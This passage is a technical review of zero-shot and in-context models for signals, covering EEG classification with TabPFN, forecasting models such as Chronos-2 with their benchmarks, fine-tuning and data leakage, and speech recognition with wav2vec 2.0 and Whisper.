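Two other systems take solved examples in their input, as GPT-3 does. *EEG Decoding in Context* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, ECHO, which trains on many small problems made up of labelled EEG examples and new recordings to classify. It can then use labelled examples from an unseen dataset without changing its weights. Like EEG-PRIME, it was tested on new datasets only for kinds of task it had trained on.

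The second system, which Cai and colleagues built themselves, uses TabPFN, the in-context model for tables, without any training on EEG. It turns each recording into a row of numbers and gives TabPFN the labelled and unlabelled rows.

Raw voltages work poorly as rows, so the system first chooses a better representation. The options include the waveform, the strength of each frequency and the way channels vary together. To choose, it computes four groups of simple statistics from the labelled recordings and measures how well each group separates the classes:

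$$r = \frac{B/n}{W/(n-K)}$$

Here $B$ is the spread between the class averages, $W$ is the spread within the classes, $n$ is the number of labelled recordings and $K$ is the number of classes. A fixed rule then picks the representation, based mainly on which group has the highest $r$. It picked frequencies for both sleep datasets and the relations between channels for both seizure datasets.

The table compares this system with CSBrain, the best of the fine-tuned EEG models in the study. Scores are balanced accuracy in per cent.

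| Task | Labelled examples in context | Guessing | TabPFN, raw voltages | TabPFN, chosen representation | CSBrain, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures (Siena) | 714 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 86.2 | 63.7 |
| Imagined speech | 4,500 | 20.0 | 44.9 | 71.5 | 60.1 |
| Motor imagery (BCIC-IV-2a) | 2,784 | 25.0 | 39.2 | 47.2 | 50.2 |
| Emotions | 6,480 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 35.1 | 55.4 |
| Sleep stages (HMC) | 52,720 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 65.1 | 72.1 |
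| Average of all ten datasets | – | – | 47.9 | 69.9 | 67.1 |

The system had the highest average, but it and CSBrain each did better on five of the ten datasets, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). Cai and colleagues tested their selection rule only on these ten well-known datasets, so it may work less well on others.

The baselines in this study may also have performed worse than they could have. EEGNet, a widely used specialist model, scored 28.8 per cent on BCIC-IV-2a here and 63.7 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' tests, although the two teams prepared and split the data differently. This 35-point gap is larger than most of the differences that EEG papers report between models.

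Even a tie with CSBrain is notable, because TabPFN was trained on artificial tables and had never processed a brain recording. The ten tasks did have the same form as its training, which was to predict missing labels from labelled rows. The system uses representations from decades of EEG research rather than self-supervised features, so the result doesn't show that such features can work without fine-tuning. Choosing the right representation raised the average by 22 points.

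The approach saves training but still needs labels. Across the ten datasets, the context held between 672 and 52,720 labelled examples, far more than the 10 to 100 that GPT-3 typically received. Some datasets may need fewer. In a separate test on HMC with a newer version of TabPFN, cutting the context from 52,720 sleep segments to 2,048 lowered balanced accuracy only from 60 to 56 per cent. A technician would still have to score a little over two nights of sleep to label that many segments.

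## Which signal models work zero-shot, and on what?

Forecasting models work on new series without fine-tuning because their pre-training task is forecasting. On the main benchmarks, the best of them beat both statistical methods and networks trained separately for each dataset. In a 2026 study, fine-tuning improved a leading model's forecasts by at most 2 to 3 per cent on medium and large datasets and made them worse on small ones. But a model that can continue a series can't necessarily classify it. Similarly, speech models trained only on audio needed transcripts before they could turn speech into text.

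### How Chronos-2 makes a forecast

Amazon's Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) is a transformer with 120 million weights. It predicts the next values of a series, such as a shop's daily sales, from past ones.

The model first puts every series on a common scale. If the past values have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, each value $y$ becomes

$$z = \sinh^{-1}\!\left(\frac{y - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

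If daily sales have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, a day with 140 sales becomes 1.44. An outlier day with 1,100 sales becomes only 4.61, so it can't dominate the training loss.

The model then cuts the series into patches and adds empty patches for the future. Each patch also records where its values fall in relative time and which of them are missing. The transformer fills in all the future patches in one pass.

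For each future step, Chronos-2 predicts 21 quantiles instead of a single number. The loss for quantile $q$ is

$$L_q = q \max(z - \hat{z}_q, 0) + (1-q) \max(\hat{z}_q - z, 0)$$

At $q = 0.9$, a forecast one unit too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and a forecast one unit too high adds 0.1. The average loss is lowest when the true value exceeds the forecast 10 per cent of the time. Finally, the model reverses the scaling to turn its predictions back into sales figures.

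Chronos-2 is trained with masked prediction, the objective behind BERT and MAE, but the masked values are at the end of the series. Its users want those values, so the model keeps its prediction head. MAE's developers discard its decoder after pretraining because few users want missing pixels.

Models trained on next-token prediction can also work zero-shot. Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* that Google's TimesFM predicts each patch from those before it, much as GPT models predict words. TiRex, a recurrent network, treats future patches as missing values, like Chronos-2. All three can forecast new series without fine-tuning, so the choice between these objectives matters less than whether a model is trained to predict what users want to know.

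### Related series and synthetic data

A sales forecast can improve if the model also receives the dates of planned promotions. Chronos-2 handles such information by alternating two kinds of attention. Time attention combines patches within one series, and group attention combines patches from different series at the same point in time. The user decides which series belong to a group and supplies any known future values.

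Ansari and colleagues illustrate this with weekly sales at Rossmann, a drugstore chain. Given only past sales, the model forecast nearly flat sales for the next quarter. When it also received data on promotions and holidays, its forecast captured the rises and falls. Its weights didn't change, so it must have inferred the effect of promotions from the shop's history, which is called in-context learning.

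Chronos-2 learned to do this from artificial data, because most large public collections contain only separate series. Its developers generated single series from random combinations of trends, seasonal cycles and other processes, and then linked them. Some links were immediate, as when a holiday affects several shops at once, and others were delayed, as when a rise in infections leads to more hospital admissions.

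The training data for forecasting single series also included real measurements, such as electricity use and taxi trips. A version trained only on synthetic data did slightly worse than the main model on two benchmarks and fell further behind on a third. As with TabPFN, a wide variety of synthetic data was enough to produce a useful zero-shot model.

### Scores against statistical and supervised models

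fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, covers fields such as energy, retail and healthcare. It compares each model's error $m_t$ on task $t$ with the error of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season. Over $T$ tasks, the skill score is

$$S = 1 - \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{m_t}{m_t^{\text{naive}}}\right)^{1/T}$$

In the 2025 report, Chronos-2 scored 47.3 per cent on quantile forecasts, which means its typical error was 52.7 per cent of the naive forecast's. TiRex scored 42.6, TimesFM-2.5 scored 42.3, and the best statistical method scored 20.6.

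That report left out models trained for individual tasks. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) added several, including neural networks and decision-tree methods. The Chronos-2 model beat the best of them by 15.1 points on quantile forecasts and 11.8 on single-value forecasts. Group attention accounted for about 4 points of its skill score.

GIFT-Eval is a benchmark of 97 tasks that mostly tests forecasts of single series. The table gives the error relative to a seasonal naive forecast, so lower is better. Chen and Wang (2026) collected these results in July 2026 in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*.

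| Model | How it was prepared | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Zero-shot | 0.485 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Zero-shot | 0.490 |
| Moirai-2.0 | Zero-shot | 0.516 |
| N-BEATS | Neural network trained for the task | 0.816 |
| DeepAR | Neural network trained for the task | 0.853 |
| Auto-ARIMA | Statistical model fitted to each series | 0.912 |

This selection does not include the strongest supervised models available. It leaves out PatchTST, a supervised transformer that Salesforce says led GIFT-Eval when the company introduced the benchmark. However, Chronos-2 beat PatchTST on fev-bench.

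Newer models have since overtaken Chronos-2. In September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) listed TimesFM-3 ahead of two versions of Chronos-2 on fev-bench. In November, *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) reported that ci-proto XL had set a new record. That result is not strictly zero-shot, because the developers fitted two constants on the benchmark's validation data before the test.

They also fine-tuned ci-proto XL to use very long histories and tested it on forecasting a household's electricity use during a planned power cut. The forecast was almost exact, even when the only earlier power cut was 2 million minutes (3.8 years) back in the input. The fine-tuning data had included artificial series with similarly rare events, so the model had been trained to learn from a distant example.

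Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas tested six zero-shot models on energy, traffic and financial data. The models beat the statistical and supervised baselines, but there was a trade-off between accurate predictions and reliable estimates of uncertainty.

### How much fine-tuning adds

Laglil and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2 and TTM-R3, a smaller IBM model, on GIFT-Eval's 23 datasets, which yield 95 test configurations across different sampling rates and forecast lengths. They compared zero-shot use with full fine-tuning, LoRA on all the training data and LoRA on 20 per cent of it. The table gives the error in quantile forecasts relative to a seasonal naive forecast.

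| Model and dataset size | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, all data | LoRA, 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, small | 0.423 | 0.577 | 0.477 | 0.471 |
| Chronos-2, medium | 0.364 | 0.387 | 0.357 | 0.394 |
| Chronos-2, large | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.301 | 0.330 |
| TTM-R3, small | 0.494 | 0.492 | 0.531 | 0.533 |
| TTM-R3, medium | 0.391 | 0.391 | 0.398 | 0.402 |
| TTM-R3, large | 0.355 | 0.350 | 0.352 | 0.351 |

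The paper's table doesn't support its abstract's claim that fine-tuning "consistently improves forecasting accuracy". Fine-tuning with LoRA on all the data reduced Chronos-2's error by 2 per cent on medium datasets and 3 per cent on large ones. On small datasets, every method made Chronos-2 worse, and full fine-tuning raised its error by 36 per cent. TTM-R3 improved by at most 1.4 per cent. Some fields benefited more. In healthcare, the best method reduced the error by 5 per cent for Chronos-2 and 7 per cent for TTM-R3.

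Laglil and colleagues also divided the results into 15 combinations of field and forecast length. Zero-shot use was best in five of these for Chronos-2 and four for TTM-R3, which they take as evidence that fine-tuning generally helps. But they compared zero-shot use with three fine-tuning options. If all four options were equally good, zero-shot use would come first in 3.75 of the 15 combinations on average.

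Better settings might increase the gains, since the team used the same defaults for every dataset. The gains may also be small because both models had already trained on some of GIFT-Eval's training data. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026), which found clear failures in zero-shot forecasting, also improved Chronos-2 by fine-tuning it in one experiment.

### Have the models seen the answers?

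A zero-shot score can be misleading if the model trained on the test data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced how the developers of 22 models had used 401 datasets. Only about 24 of the datasets (6 per cent) had never been used to pre-train or fine-tune any of the models, so a fair comparison of all 22 is limited to those. Many of the other datasets are still useful for comparing two models, which requires only data that neither has trained on.

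Overlaps between pre-training and test data are hard to find because the same data appears in different collections under different names, scales and sampling rates. One set of electricity readings is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in another. Lag-Llama was pre-trained on an Australian electricity demand dataset that served as an unseen test for Chronos and TimesFM. Meyer and colleagues cite documented leaks that improved test scores by more than 50 per cent.

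Information about the test data can leak into training even after every copy of that data is removed, because different series from the same period can move together. For example, a model trained on Germany's DAX share index through the COVID-19 crash would already have learned the shape of the crash before forecasting the American S&P 500 over the same months, even if it had never received the American data.

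The possible advantage depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two series. If a model knew one series exactly, the best linear prediction of the other would leave a fraction

$$1 - \rho^2$$

of its variance unexplained. With a correlation of 0.9, only 19 per cent would be left. Real models should gain less than this, because they don't remember every series exactly and must also recognise which period they are forecasting. By default, Chronos-2 receives the relative positions of values in time, not their dates.

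Testing a model on events that happened after its training ended prevents both kinds of leakage, provided the developers publish the cut-off date. Competitions such as M6, which asked for forecasts of future asset prices, are stricter because nobody has the answers when the forecasts are made.

Leakage probably doesn't explain most of Chronos-2's success. Its developers report that its training data included none of the fev-bench datasets, though it overlapped with the training portions of some GIFT-Eval datasets. Stronger evidence comes from a version trained only on synthetic data, which could not have learned the shape of a crash from a related index but still did only slightly worse on GIFT-Eval.

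Small differences between leading models are less trustworthy. Meyer and colleagues cite an analysis in which choosing four favourable test datasets could make 46 per cent of the models look best. Hyndman warns in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* that a model that narrowly leads a benchmark may do poorly on genuinely new data.

### New series, but not new kinds of problem

Language models can take on entirely different tasks zero-shot, but Meyer and colleagues argue that forecasting models extend only "to new time series rather than new problem types". Classification and anomaly detection are useful tests of this claim.

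Forecasting models still need labels to classify signals. Chronos-2 could continue a brain recording, but it would produce more voltages, not the name of a sleep stage. A user could enter the past sleep stages as a second series and have the model forecast the next ones, but someone would first have to label the past stages. *When, Not How Much* (2026) cites a workshop paper that calls forecasting models "strong zero-shot feature extractors" for classification. As with images, though, a classifier on top of those features still needs labelled examples.

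Anomaly detection is closer to forecasting. A program can flag any value outside the range the model predicted, and Ansari and colleagues included the 1 and 99 per cent quantiles partly for this purpose. But unusual values aren't always faults. Even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, 2 per cent of normal values fall outside that range. For a sensor that takes a reading every minute, that means

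$$0.02 \times 1{,}440 \approx 29$$

false alarms a day. Someone still has to decide how unusual a value must be and which anomalies matter. A fault that keeps the readings within their normal range would go unnoticed.

MOMENT shows how closely the training task has to match the user's task. It learned by filling in patches hidden at random throughout a series. Meyer and colleagues call it a notable exception among forecasting models because its output layer needs fine-tuning. Filling a gap with data on both sides is easier than predicting the future, and MOMENT's pre-training, unlike Chronos-2's, didn't concentrate on forecasting. MOMENT can flag anomalies without further training by comparing its reconstruction with the measured values, but it needs labels to name classes.

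A newer model, TS-ICL (Le Naour, Nabil and Petralia, 2026), can forecast future values and fill in missing past ones without fine-tuning. It represents a series as pairs of times and values and can predict the value at any requested time, so both tasks are the same kind of prediction.

Le Naour and colleagues tested TS-ICL's ability to fill gaps on 33 datasets, with four patterns of missing data in each. Its average error was 17 per cent lower than that of TabICLv2-TS, an in-context model for tables adapted to time series. It also beat two neural networks trained separately for each dataset. But TS-ICL's developers had trained it both to fill gaps and to forecast, by hiding single points, longer stretches or the end of a series. This broader training is why it handles a wider range of tasks than Chronos-2.

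TabPFN-3.5 comes closer to a counterexample. It is a general model for tables and was not fine-tuned on time series, yet it came sixth of 29 methods on fev-bench. A separate program first turns the series into a table, with a row of calendar and seasonal features for each past or future value. Forecasting is a new use of TabPFN, but the program converts it into the kind of problem TabPFN was trained to solve.

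Language models may be another exception. *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMTime, which writes past values as strings of digits and has a frozen language model continue them. The language model wasn't trained specifically to forecast, although continuing a sequence is what it does with any text. The paper points out that LLMTime and Chronos are both called zero-shot, even though LLMTime relies on training on text and Chronos on training on time series.

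### Two routes to speech recognition

Facebook's wav2vec 2.0, released in 2020, learned from recordings without transcripts. It turned the audio into a sequence of short frames, hid some of them and learned to pick out the correct representation of each hidden frame from among 100 wrong ones. This taught it to distinguish speech sounds, but its training didn't link those sounds to letters.

Developers therefore added an output layer and fine-tuned the model on transcribed speech. Self-supervised pre-training greatly reduced the amount of transcribed speech they needed. After pre-training on 53,000 hours of audio, the model needed only ten minutes of it to reach a word error rate of 4.8 per cent on clear recordings of audiobooks, with help from a separate language model.

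OpenAI used supervised learning to train Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. Whisper could transcribe new recordings without fine-tuning. On clear audiobook recordings, Whisper and a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on audiobooks both got 2.7 per cent of words wrong. On other collections of English speech, including meetings and telephone calls, Whisper made about 55 per cent fewer errors on average than the wav2vec 2.0 model.

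Whisper was trained on hundreds of times as much transcribed speech as the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, from far more varied sources, so this comparison doesn't show that supervised training produces better features. Whisper's zero-shot success was on new recordings, but not on a new task, since it had been trained to transcribe speech.

Whisper predicts transcripts one token at a time, so its loss has the same form as GPT's. Unlike wav2vec 2.0, which is pretrained on audio alone, Whisper is trained on audio paired with transcripts. A recording doesn't contain its own transcript, so predicting hidden parts of the audio can't teach a model how to spell the words. Forecasting models don't need separate labels, because the future values they learn to predict are already in the time series.

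More recent systems combine the two routes. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, has an encoder with up to 7 billion weights. Meta trained it first on unlabelled audio, using the wav2vec 2.0 method, and then on transcribed speech, and the system can transcribe more than 1,600 languages. One version can attempt a new language without fine-tuning, but it still needs a few transcribed clips in its input.
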